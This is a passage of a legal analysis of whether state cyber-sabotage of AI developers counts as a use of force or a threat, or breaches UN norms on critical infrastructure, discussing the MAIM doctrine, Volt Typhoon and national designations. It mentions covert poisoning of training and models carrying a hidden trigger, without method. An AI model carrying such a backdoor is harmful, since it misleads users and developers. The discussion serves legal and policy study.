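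In 1999 Schmitt proposed six factors that he expected states to consider in doubtful cases. The Tallinn experts adopted them and added several more, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. A 2022 manual for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard settled on eight:

1. Severity: how serious the consequences are, including how widely they spread and how long they last. Physical harm to people or property is enough on its own, and mere inconvenience never is.
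2. Immediacy: how soon the consequences appear. Sudden harm leaves less time to settle a dispute peacefully.
3. Directness: how short the chain of causes is between the act and the harm. An explosion harms people directly, while an embargo works through markets.
4. Invasiveness: how far the operation penetrates another state's systems, and how secure those systems were meant to be.
5. Measurability: how easily the victim can identify and count the harm.
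6. Military character: how closely the operation is connected with armed forces or military activity.
7. State involvement: how near the state was to the operation, from carrying it out to merely helping.
8. Presumptive legality: whether the act belongs to a type that international law generally allows, such as propaganda, espionage or economic pressure.

These factors were Schmitt's prediction of how governments would judge whether an operation is a use of force. They do not come from any treaty or court ruling. The Netherlands endorses the approach but says the factors are not binding legal criteria. Other states choose which factors to use and sometimes add their own. Nobody has assigned the factors weights, except that severity alone can decide a case.

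### The same cluster with and without broken chips

Two hypothetical cases that differ only in physical damage show how far the factors can determine whether sabotage is a use of force. In each, State A's intelligence service hacks a private developer's cluster of new chips worth $500 million. In the first case, it overheats the chips until they fail, and the developer has replacements running a month later. In the second, it locks the cluster for a month, after which every chip works again. In both cases, the developer loses the training run in progress and has to start over, so the project is delayed by the same amount.

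The cases differ most clearly in severity. The first ruins $500 million of property, which is enough by itself to make it a use of force under Schmitt's definition. In the second, the developer loses the use of its chips for a month. If the chips would have lasted four years, that wastes about $10 million of their value, roughly a fiftieth of the loss in the first case. The loss of the training run adds the same amount to both. The second case is clearly more than an inconvenience, but nobody is hurt and the public loses no service. Whether it affects a critical national interest depends on how much State B's government was relying on the model.

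The two operations are equally immediate, because both clusters stop at once. Covert corruption of training would score much lower on immediacy, since the developer may not discover the harm for months. The two operations are also nearly equal in directness, because State A's commands overheat the chips in one case and lock the machines in the other, with few intervening steps. The developer's later losses, such as customers who move to a competitor, are indirect in both cases.

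Two operations are equally invasive if State A had to defeat the same defenses in each. Invasiveness is also a poor guide here, because spying can be just as invasive as sabotage, and Schmitt accepts that remote spying is not force. By this factor alone, stealing model weights might look as forceful as destroying the cluster.

The cost of broken chips is easier to measure because the developer can produce an invoice for the replacements. The developer can also count the days of an outage, but it can only guess what the lost model would have been worth, whether or not the sabotage broke any chips.

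State involvement is at the highest level in both cases because a state agency carried out the operation. Military character is also the same in both, and probably low if a civilian agency attacks a commercial project. It would be higher if State A's cyber command carried out the operation or if the developer was training the model for State B's armed forces.

The remaining factor is presumptive legality. State A could call the month's outage a form of economic pressure, which states are generally free to exert. This argument is weak because State A disabled someone else's machines rather than withholding its own trade, as it would in an embargo. However, it is stronger than any argument State A could make for destroying the machines.

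The first case is therefore a use of force, and the second probably is not. But the factors contributed little to that result. Five of the eight barely distinguish the cases, and severity decides mainly because it is defined so that physical damage is enough for a use of force. Relying on that definition to decide whether harm without damage can count is somewhat circular.

In 2007, cyberattacks that came mostly from Russia disrupted Estonia's government, banks and news agencies. They caused no deaths, injuries or physical damage, but they affected the whole society, and Schmitt thought they arguably amounted to a use of force if a state was responsible. Losing one company's cluster for a month is far less serious. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* is more cautious about a similar case. In its scenario, a hostile intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands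 of homes, many of them for days, without breaking anything, and the analysis finds it doubtful that this is a use of force. If that is right, locking a training cluster is very unlikely to qualify.

According to the same analysis, calling the blackout a use of force may not matter much in practice. If it is force but not an armed attack, the victim has the same unilateral responses as for any other breach. The label matters more if the victim takes the American view that every use of force entitles it to respond with force.

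### States that do not require physical damage

Some governments have left room for a lower threshold. France wrote in 2019 that it does not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force. It would consider circumstances including whether the attacker was military, how deep the intrusion went, its actual or intended effects, and what the target was. The Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule out that a cyber operation with "a very serious financial or economic impact" would qualify as a use of force. Denmark has said something similar about the malfunction of a country's financial system.

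Norway went further in 2021, saying that sabotage of a state's banking system, or other operations with widespread economic effects, may amount to force. Ireland's 2023 position includes significant impairment of critical infrastructure. Italy calls the question controversial. Finland wants more discussion and warns that any interpretation should serve the Charter's purpose of preventing escalation.

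These statements are cautious, and their examples involve whole economies or essential services. A developer's lost training run is not on that scale, even if its share price falls sharply. The French position probably gives State B its best argument, because it lists breaking into military systems to weaken France's defenses as a possible use of force. State B could make a similar claim if State A shut down a developer's model that State B's armed forces already used to plan operations.

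France also says that financing people to carry out cyberattacks against it could be a use of force. This is difficult to reconcile with the *Nicaragua* judgment, which held that the mere supply of funds was not. France may want to deter attackers as much as to describe the law.

Garcia argues in *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States* that the law should expand to cover economic harm and attacks on critical infrastructure. Garcia's reason is that poorer countries have weaker defenses, so a rule that counts only physical damage leaves them exposed to operations that can paralyze a government. This is a good reason, but it concerns what the law should become. However, a lower threshold for what counts as force, combined with the American view of self-defense, would give states more occasions to respond to hacking with military force.

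Schmitt predicted in 2011 that states would increasingly treat doubtful cases as uses of force. Their policy papers have moved somewhat in that direction, but Brazil said in 2021 that nobody had yet accused a state of using force over an actual cyber operation.

The table compares the stricter and looser approaches. Its last column uses the majority view of what counts as an armed attack, but the United States treats any use of force as one.

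| Operation | Force, if physical damage is required | Force, if severe non-physical effects can count | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | No | No | No |
| Covert corruption of training | No | Very unlikely, unless the armed forces depend on the model | No |
| Shutdown without physical damage | No | Unlikely for one company's cluster | Very unlikely |
| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Yes, if the damage is significant | Yes, if the damage is significant | Disputed, as with Stuxnet |
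| Physical strike | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

### Announcing MAIM as policy

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal in a given case, "the threat to use such force will likewise be illegal". Whether a state can lawfully announce MAIM as its policy therefore depends on whether it could lawfully carry it out.

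A government that adopted Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan could breach Article 2(4)'s ban on threats of force, although private authors cannot breach it by publishing a paper. According to Schmitt, a threat must be communicated, openly or by implication, for coercive effect, but it need not include a specific demand. If State A hides destructive malware in State B's cluster, it makes no threat as long as State B is unaware of the malware. State A may be making a threat if it lets State B find the malware as a warning.

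MAIM depends on this kind of communication. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. They also say the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections of a rival's projects. A government that followed this advice would be combining a threat with a demand, which is close to how Japan defines a threat of force.

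Only some rungs of the ladder involve force, however. A state can threaten espionage, weight theft or the quiet degradation of training runs without violating Article 2(4), and can probably threaten to delete code too, although an open demand may still be a prohibited intervention. Making chips fail is force once the damage is significant. Attacks on cooling systems and power plants are force if they are likely to break equipment or injure people, but on the prevailing view a mere interruption probably is not. Missile strikes on data centers are always force, as would be most of the broader hostilities at the top of the ladder.

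A government that endorsed the whole escalation ladder would therefore be threatening force, even if it added, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. The upper rungs deter only if rivals believe the government might use them.

MAIM's defenders could answer that a general policy is too vague to be a threat. Finland says that a threat must be "sufficiently precise and directed against another State", and a white paper that reserves the right to act against dangerous AI names no country, project or date. This argument might well hold for a single ambiguous sentence. It is less convincing when only a few countries have projects the policy could apply to, since a threat can be implied. It also conflicts with the strategy itself, which calls for clearly communicated escalation ladders. Explaining clearly what a government will do and when makes the policy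 a better deterrent, but also makes it more plainly a threat.

A government could also limit the policy to operations below the threshold of force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing more cyberattacks so that states can avoid physical ones, and a state could promise to corrupt training runs but never to damage equipment. This would comply with Article 2(4), but it would deter less, because a rival with good backups might accept the risk of losing a training run. Some of the recommended cyberattacks, such as undermining cooling or power systems, could also cause unintended physical damage.

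The other possible answer is self-defense, since a state may threaten force that it could lawfully use. The comparison with nuclear deterrence seems to give this answer only limited support. The Court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence as a policy, and said that whether it involves an unlawful threat depends on the use of force that the state has in mind. A nuclear power ordinarily threatens to retaliate after an attack on itself or its allies, whereas a state following MAIM threatens to strike before any attack, in response to research that no general rule of international law forbids.

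Schmitt gives one example of a lawful threat and one of an unlawful threat. A state may threaten destructive cyberattacks on another's military infrastructure if that state unlawfully sends forces across a border. It may not threaten another state's critical infrastructure to make it give up territory. A threat to destroy a data center if its owner keeps training a model is closer to the unlawful example, unless the training is itself an armed attack or the start of one.

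## What the UN cyber norms say about critical infrastructure

The rules on sovereignty, intervention and force apply to any target, so they give a power station no special status in peacetime. But under norm (f), one of the eleven norms that UN members agreed in 2015, states should not use cyber means to damage critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and services that a state considers vital to its society. If AI developers counted as critical infrastructure, this would seem to rule out most of the test operations. The norm is voluntary, however, and it covers less than many summaries suggest.

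### From the 2015 report to the Global Mechanism

Government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on the norms in the summer of 2015. On December 23, the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all states to use their report as a guide. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The British and American governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

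In 2018 Russia and the United States proposed rival ways to continue the work, and the General Assembly accepted both. One proposal created a new group of experts from 25 countries, and the other created a working group open to every UN member. Both groups finished in 2021. The working group reaffirmed the norms by consensus, which gave them the support of the whole membership, while the experts wrote guidance on how to apply each one. A second working group met from 2021 to July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the group's central dispute about norms was whether to concentrate on the existing ones or write more. Its final report left the eleven norms unchanged.

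The same report set out the design of a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Its two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists the first group's topic as emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, and Australia and Egypt as the discussion leaders. (The UN usually refers to anything cyber as ICTs, short for information and communications technologies.) The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, has issued a proposal for topics, a pool of experts and, on November 16, guiding questions.

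*The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* (Rupp 2026) proposed critical infrastructure as the group's subject for its first two years. In July, China insisted on consensus and objected to any procedure that let the chair pick topics based on which seemed to have more support. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the consensus rule in effect gives every state a veto. The Mechanism is therefore unlikely to adopt anything about attacks on AI developers unless the United States, China and Russia can all accept it.

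### The wording of norm (f)

Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* reproduces the norm's full text. The norm covers states that "conduct or knowingly support" certain activities, and because it includes support, it reaches further than the law on attribution. If State A pays and equips a hacker group to corrupt training runs, it has knowingly supported the corruption even if it lacks the effective control needed to attribute the group's acts to the state. Awareness alone is not support, and American agencies alleged only awareness of the distillation campaigns.

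The norm applies only to "ICT activity", so it does not cover a missile strike on a data center, which the UN Charter already prohibits.

The most important words in the norm are "contrary to its obligations under international law", because they limit it to activity that some other rule already forbids. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, did not include them when he proposed a similar norm in a speech in Seoul in May 2015. The grammar suggests that the words set a condition, rather than describe all damage to critical infrastructure as unlawful. The 2015 experts' statement that the norms do not seek to limit action that is otherwise consistent with international law supports this reading. The qualifier was presumably also useful to governments that wanted to keep countermeasures, self-defense and wartime attacks available.

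Whether norm (f) applies can therefore depend on the dispute about sovereignty. If State A shuts down a cluster for three weeks without coercing anyone, the German government would probably see a violation of sovereignty, and the norm could apply. The British government does not recognize a rule against violating sovereignty in cyber operations, so it could argue that State A broke no obligation and that norm (f) does not apply.

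Next, the activity must be one that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use and operation "to provide services to the public". A state that meant only to copy files and accidentally crashed the cooling system has not intentionally damaged anything. It is unclear whether impairment must also be intentional. The phrase about services seems to apply to impairment and not to damage, so ruined chips would count whether or not the public was using them. An outage would count only if it impaired a service to the public, which a cluster provides when it answers customers' questions but not while it is still training a model. Norm (f) thus protects a released model better than an unfinished one, although a worried rival would most want to stop the unfinished one.

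Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, according to Digital Watch's summary of the 2021 guidance. The experts gave examples such as health care, energy, water, finance, telecommunications and elections. They did not list AI, but they said that states could designate other kinds of infrastructure and that omitting something from the list did not mean condoning attacks on it. State B could therefore designate its AI developers, as some governments have done with data centers.

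The table assumes that State B has designated the developer's facilities.

| Operation | Already contrary to international law? | Damage, or impaired service to the public? | Covered by norm (f)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Disputed | No | No |
| Covert corruption of training | Disputed | Only if the public relies on the result | Doubtful |
| Shutdown without physical damage | Probably, if sovereignty is a rule | Yes for a cluster that serves customers, probably not for one that only trains | Depends on the cluster |
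| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Yes, if the damage is significant | Yes | Yes |
| Physical strike | Yes | Yes | No, because it is not ICT activity |

The only clear case is the destruction of hardware by cyber means, and the prohibition of force probably covers that already.

### Protecting infrastructure, supply chains and vulnerabilities

Under norm (g), states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm G* lists measures from the 2021 guidance, such as security requirements and a system for classifying incidents by seriousness. Better security makes all four cyber operations harder. The guidance also encourages cross-border cooperation where infrastructure in one country serves others. This would fit a Gulf state that hosts an American developer's cluster. If State B neglects its defenses, that does not give State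 A a right to attack.

Under norm (i), which concerns supply chains, states should take reasonable steps to keep ICT products trustworthy, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions". This norm fits covert corruption best. A model poisoned to respond to a secret trigger almost literally has a harmful hidden function, whether or not anyone has designated its developer as critical infrastructure. The norm would also apply to hardware destruction if State A tampered with the chips' software before delivery. It might even cover poisoned training data that a developer downloads itself, but only if a dataset counts as an ICT product.

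Under norm (j), states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities (flaws that let attackers in) and share information on how to fix them. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in the software of a foreign AI cluster has an incentive to keep it secret, because it could use the flaw for any of the four cyber operations, including weight theft. But a norm merely to encourage reporting is weak, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

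### AI in the UN talks

The working group's 2025 report notes a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and the data used to train them, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Covert corruption threatens both the systems and the data, but the remark concerns threats and does not change the norms.

At the July 2026 plenary, delegations discussed AI mostly as a tool for hackers, but a few also discussed it as a target. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debates, Singapore's delegate spoke of the need to "defend AI as a target", and Colombia's raised attacks on AI systems. Estonia mentioned the manipulation and poisoning of AI systems, but stressed that the Mechanism was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance. Botswana warned that a single attack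 on a major cloud provider could cut off essential public services.

Switzerland expressed concern about the technical infrastructure the internet depends on, including data centers, submarine cables and satellite networks. The 2021 experts had said that such infrastructure can be critical because it serves several countries at once. A data center that hosts thousands of websites fits that description much better than one that only trains a model.

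Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI, because the existing ones do not depend on any particular technology. But in the United Nations transcript of the debate on norms, China's delegate put AI first among the subjects that need new ones and called for "a barrier for the frontier AI models" against security and geopolitical risks. China also asked for stronger norms on critical infrastructure. It said states should not damage such infrastructure and, though the passage is garbled, apparently also that they should not steal key data from it. If a developer's weights counted as key data, such a norm would cover their theft, which norm (f) does not.

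A norm about frontier models could also help an acting state. If states agreed that governments should restrict access to dangerous models, State A could accuse State B of ignoring the agreement. If the norm were voluntary, the accusation would be political and would not legally justify sabotage.

According to the United Nations transcript of July 21, Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of combined cyber and military attacks on data centers and AI infrastructure, among other targets. The American delegate, who spoke later that morning, did not respond to the allegation about data centers, but told Iran's representative, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing". In the same speech, the American delegate said that states should not conduct or support malicious cyber activity against critical infrastructure.

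### What "voluntary" means

A state that ignores a voluntary norm does not thereby breach a legal obligation, so it incurs no legal responsibility. If State A violates norm (f), State B cannot claim reparation or take countermeasures on that ground alone. The norms also do not restrict otherwise lawful action, so a government that regards stealing model weights as lawful espionage can maintain that position.

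This weakens State B's position less than it might seem, because norm (f) covers only activity that is already unlawful. Anyone who breaches it has also broken a binding rule, and State B can rely on that rule instead. The norm's added effect is political. Switzerland told the July plenary that the norms reflect the international community's expectations and allow that community to assess what states do, and the Dutch delegate said they create "a degree of mutual expectations".

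The European Union tried to explain the difference between international law and the norms with the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Its delegate said that international law prohibits states from using ransomware to interfere coercively in another state's affairs, while under the norms they should not use it to disrupt critical infrastructure. This makes norm (f) sound like a freestanding ban, but under its text the disruption would also have to violate a rule of international law, such as sovereignty. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) also omits this condition when it sums up the norm as the "non-targeting of critical civilian infrastructure on which the public depends".

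### Volt Typhoon and the record since 2015

States have not kept to the norm very well. A year after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, hackers cut power in part of Kyiv, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. In July 2026 the British delegate accused Russian intelligence services of recently attempting an attack on Poland's energy infrastructure that could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. The failed attempt does not fit neatly within the text of norm (f), which refers to activity that damages or impairs critical infrastructure and does not mention attempts.

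The most revealing case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. Microsoft and several governments exposed the group in May 2023, after it had broken into networks on Guam, where the United States has major military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations and kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It relied mainly on administrative tools already on the computers, which made it hard to distinguish from ordinary staff. The agencies thought China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States, because they judged that the group's choice of targets did not fit spying.

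China denies any involvement, and one of its government agencies has called the group an American invention. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

On the public record, this is probably not a plain violation of norm (f). The American agencies described access and preparation but no blackout or broken pump, and access alone does not damage infrastructure or impair its services. The norm also covers only activity that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law, and states disagree about whether such access is unlawful. The United States has avoided committing to a sovereignty rule, which makes it harder to say which obligation China broke.

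If this reading is correct, a state can stay inside another country's power grid for years without violating the norm until it turns the power off. State A could likewise enter an AI developer's training cluster, learn how to overheat the chips and then wait. Any state that wanted to make the threats in MAIM credible would probably have to do something like this in advance, and doing so would not violate norm (f) even if State B had designated the cluster as critical infrastructure.

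The United States may have done much the same. The *New York Times* reported in June 2019 that US Cyber Command had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied the report. The diplomats who discuss the norms know about the practice, since Singapore told the July plenary, without naming anyone, that sophisticated hacking groups "preposition themselves for future disruptive activities".

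### Whether norm (f) could become custom

The argument that norm (f) is turning into binding customary law relies on repetition. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, and that a series of them may show its gradual development. UN members have repeatedly endorsed the norms by consensus since 2015. Some governments also speak of them as more than suggestions. In July, Vanuatu called norm (f) a "commitment", and Kiribati called each norm a promise. Ukraine and the United States both restated norm (f) without the words about international law. Violations would not defeat the argument if other states condemned them as violations of law.

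But the documents that repeat the norms also describe them as voluntary and non-binding, so these documents are poor evidence of *opinio juris*. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself. Governments' other statements at the July plenary also suggest that states do not regard the norms as binding law. Cuba asked for a treaty because the existing norms depend on "the political will of states". Russia also pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Pakistan wanted clear commitments that health care, energy and water are off-limits, which suggests that it does not think existing law protects them well enough. The American delegate ruled out a binding agreement as long as some members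 were attacking others.

Norm (f) also applies only to activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it would create no new obligation if states came to regard it as law exactly as written. A customary rule would have to drop that qualifier to add protection for AI developers or anyone else, and states have never agreed to a version without it. The short restatements by Ukraine and the United States are weak evidence that states now would, since a delegate summarizing a norm from memory or to save time may leave words out without meaning to change it.

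Norm (f) is not customary law today, and repeating it in the same form will probably not make it so. It is more likely to influence the law indirectly. The United Kingdom's examples of prohibited intervention and Ireland's position on the use of force already mention essential services. Governments that take this approach may judge an outage at a facility designated as critical infrastructure more severely than the same outage at an ordinary business.

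## Would naming AI developers critical infrastructure forbid sabotage?

Several governments have added data centers to the infrastructure they consider vital, and American advocacy groups want the US government to add the whole AI industry. Listing AI developers would not by itself forbid other states from sabotaging them, because a national list is domestic law and cannot create obligations for a foreign state. It mostly changes what the listed companies and their own government have to do, though it can also affect how existing international rules apply to an attack.

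### What governments have listed so far

A government's list of critical infrastructure can include data centers, the cloud services that rent out computing power, or the companies that train AI models. Some developers own their data centers, but many rent them, so listing a data center may not cover the developer that uses it.

The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. As Tsvetelina van Benthem notes in her October 2026 article for EJIL: Talk!, the government also plans to designate them as essential services. Such designations oblige operators to reduce risks and report incidents. Renting space in a British data center does not make a developer critical national infrastructure.

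The NIS2 directive of 2022, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, lists cloud computing providers and data center providers in its first annex, as Jabbour points out in *When data centres become targets*, an article for the World Economic Forum. The annex does not mention AI developers, though a developer that also sells computing power could count as a cloud provider. A second annex includes organizations that do experimental development for commercial use, which might describe some AI laboratories.

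A U.S. presidential memorandum of April 2024 designated data centers as a critical part of the country's infrastructure, according to New America, a Washington research institute. But data centers are still not a separate sector among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the federal government recognizes. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers the seventeenth.

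President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. Kurosaki writes that it directs agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of AI systems "as critical national infrastructure", which sounds like a designation. Other descriptions are more modest. According to *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the order aims to upgrade the government's own cyber defenses, set up a voluntary framework for advanced models and strengthen criminal enforcement against AI misuse. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from foreign adversaries.

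Kurosaki probably overstates what the order did, because people were still asking for the AI industry to be designated critical infrastructure afterwards. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) that the AI sector "lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure". Industry groups were still lobbying for that recognition in November, according to Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026).

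China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires data centers to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats, as New America notes. The law gives extra protection to "critical information infrastructure" in fields such as communications, energy and finance, and to other systems whose destruction, loss of function or data leaks could seriously endanger national security. The law does not name AI developers, but Chinese regulators could fit one into that definition. The Chinese definition includes data leaks, while the American definition considers only a system's "incapacity or destruction", neither of which happens when a spy copies a developer's weights.

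Russia's Decree 604 of August 24, 2026 lets the government take temporary control of businesses that fail to protect critical infrastructure, including from Ukrainian drones. Morgan Lewis' *Russia's President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) lists the sectors covered, which include energy, industry, communications, transport and utilities, plus any other facility important for national security, economic stability or the population's well-being. The list does not name data centers or AI developers. However, Antoniuk's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026) reports that the decree is affecting data centers, especially those that host systems for government agencies, banks and major service providers.

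| | Data centers | Cloud services | AI developers as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Designated in 2024 | Not part of the 2024 designation | Not named |
| United States | Recognized as important, but not a separate sector | Not a separate sector | Not named |
| European Union | Listed | Listed | Not named, though some may fit another category |
| China | Must take security measures, and regulators can treat them as critical | Regulators can treat them as critical | Not named |
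| Russia | Not named, but reportedly affected | Not named | Not named |

None of the five lists includes AI developers as a category of critical infrastructure. The British and EU lists cover data centers, which State A damages if it ruins chips. But if it steals weights or corrupts a training run, it harms the developer and may leave the data center undamaged. The existing lists therefore best fit the destruction of hardware, which the prohibition of force probably already covers.

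### The argument in five premises

Suppose that State B goes further and lists its AI developers by name. The argument that this forbids sabotage relies on norm (f), the voluntary UN norm against using cyber means to damage critical infrastructure, and needs five premises:

1. The developer is critical infrastructure.
2. Norm (f) covers infrastructure of this kind.
3. Norm (f) binds State A.
4. State A's operation damages the infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public.
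5. The operation is contrary to State A's other obligations under international law.

If all five are true, international law forbids the operation. State B can perhaps make the developer critical infrastructure by changing its own law, but it has little or no power over the other four.

### Whose list counts

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for designating a new sector: its parts must serve a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

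Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the AI industry meets these tests. The group's evidence is mostly about AI systems already in use. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, border officials use it to analyze crossing patterns, and banks have relied on it for over a decade to detect fraud. These uses are a good reason to protect the systems that these institutions depend on, but a weaker reason to protect a model still in training, because no agency or bank uses it yet.

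One could reply that falling behind a rival in AI would itself be debilitating for national security. This reply has some basis, since the American list of critical infrastructure already includes the defense industry, which builds weapons for wars that may never happen. But a rival could easily reject this argument, especially if it thinks the unfinished model is the danger.

UN practice suggests that State A has to accept State B's list of critical infrastructure, at least in principle. *Protecting Transnational Critical Information Infrastructure* (Andersen and Broeders, 2023) calls the choice of what to list a "national prerogative" and notes that countries differ greatly in what they consider critical. It argues that diplomats have discussed the subject constructively partly because they have avoided specifics.

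That approach works as long as no state invokes its list against another. If State B had the final say, it could list its own military hackers' headquarters and claim that the norm protects it. If State A may dispute the list, listing a developer does not settle whether the norm protects it. The best compromise is probably for states to respect each other's lists when outsiders can see why the public needs the facility. Power stations and hospitals easily pass this test. An AI developer might pass it for a model that millions of people use, but would struggle to pass it for an unreleased one.

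A government can also list sites abroad as critical infrastructure. A State Department cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010 named foreign mines, factories and landing points for undersea cables that the United States considered vital. The United States could list an American developer's cluster in a Gulf state in the same way, but this would not give it a territorial claim, because the cluster would still be on the Gulf state's territory. The Gulf state might choose not to list it.

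### A voluntary norm stays voluntary

State B cannot make norm (f) binding by adding a company to a list, because one state's legislation does not bind another.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, which analyzes the hypothetical attack on a power grid, concludes that international law has not developed a separate rule against cyber operations on critical infrastructure. One reason it gives is that these operations are frequent and the states in a position to react have mostly not condemned them specifically. That reason may be weaker now, because the evidence cited for it dates mainly from 2015 to 2017 and governments have accused each other more openly since then. The other reasons still hold. The 2015 experts called the norms "recommendations for consideration by States", and they wrote that a state "should not" carry out such activity, rather than "shall not", the usual wording for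 a legal duty.

A government can ask a rival to respect its list. At their Geneva summit in June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors and said that they should be off limits to attack. The two governments did not announce a binding agreement. If they had signed one, the agreement would have bound Russia, and the list would only have defined which sectors it covered. A treaty between State A and State B could protect AI developers whether or not either country's domestic law called them critical.

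### A cluster that serves nobody yet

Norm (f) covers a shutdown only if it impairs a service to the public, and a cluster that only trains provides none.

This objection will probably apply to a smaller share of computing over time. Jabbour distinguishes training, which happens in episodes, from inference, the continuous running of a finished model to answer requests. As payments, logistics and health care come to depend on inference, an outage starts to resemble a power cut. He cites a McKinsey estimate that inference will account for more than half of all AI computing by 2030.

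Many clusters can both serve customers and train models. A developer might switch between the two from one month to the next, and State A may be unable to tell from outside which is happening. Even a finished model may not serve the public, because its developer may use it only for its own research before deciding whether to release it.

Destroying a training cluster could also affect the public indirectly. The American Security Project writes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. If so, a developer that loses its training cluster may move the work to chips that were serving customers, and the service would slow down or stop. The norm's text does not make clear whether this counts as impairment. However, if the shortage was well known, State A would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee this.

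### Why the argument is circular

Norm (f) applies only to activity that is already "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law. Anyone invoking the norm must therefore first show that the sabotage breaks some other rule. That is enough to prove that international law forbids the sabotage, whether or not the developer is listed as critical infrastructure or provides public services.

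Suppose that State A's hackers burn out ten thousand chips, and a lawyer for State B shows that this was an unlawful use of force. Suppose instead that they copy a model's weights, and the lawyer applies a test of sovereignty that requires harmful effects. The lawyer finds no violation. Norm (f) then does not apply, because it covers only acts that already violate international law, and listing the developer as critical infrastructure makes no difference. Arguing that the theft is unlawful because it violates norm (f) would be circular.

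A norm can be written without reference to existing law. Andersen and Broeders quote a 2017 proposal by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts from inside and outside government. It says that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet, which includes its routing and naming systems and its cables. Worded this way, the proposal would add a new prohibition if states made it binding. It would not help most AI developers, because a training cluster is not part of how the internet works. But for the argument to succeed, norm (f) would also have to omit any reference to existing law.

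### Germany's position

Apart from its possible effect under norm (f), a designation could also influence whether an operation violates sovereignty. The German government's view is that an attack on critical infrastructure, or on a "company of special public interest", may indicate that a state's territorial sovereignty has been violated. But the target's status "cannot in and of itself constitute a violation", partly because states have no uniform definitions of these terms. Germany adds that an operation against a company with neither status may also violate sovereignty.

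Germany looks mainly at an operation's effects. Physical damage on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty. A substantial loss of function can also be a violation, even if only software is affected, depending on all the circumstances, and a violation is highly probable if the loss leads to substantial physical effects elsewhere. Negligible effects are not enough. State A therefore violates State B's sovereignty if it ruins the chips of a small developer not listed as critical infrastructure, but probably not if it takes a famous, listed developer's website offline for five minutes.

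The phrase "company of special public interest" may be useful to AI developers because it could cover even those that rent all their computing power and are therefore hard to describe as infrastructure.

Van Benthem similarly writes in EJIL: Talk! that designating AI tools and facilities "may affect the application of obligations deriving from state sovereignty". She applies the Tallinn Manual's two grounds for a violation and assumes for this purpose that sovereignty is a binding rule. The British government, which has designated its data centers, rejects that assumption for cyber operations. It would therefore have to change its view of the law before it could use the designation to support a claim about sovereignty.

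Van Benthem's and Germany's positions are compatible because a designation can affect how a rule applies without deciding the outcome. Similarly, a building's listing as a historic monument affects how seriously a court takes a broken window, but does not show who broke it or whether it was an accident.

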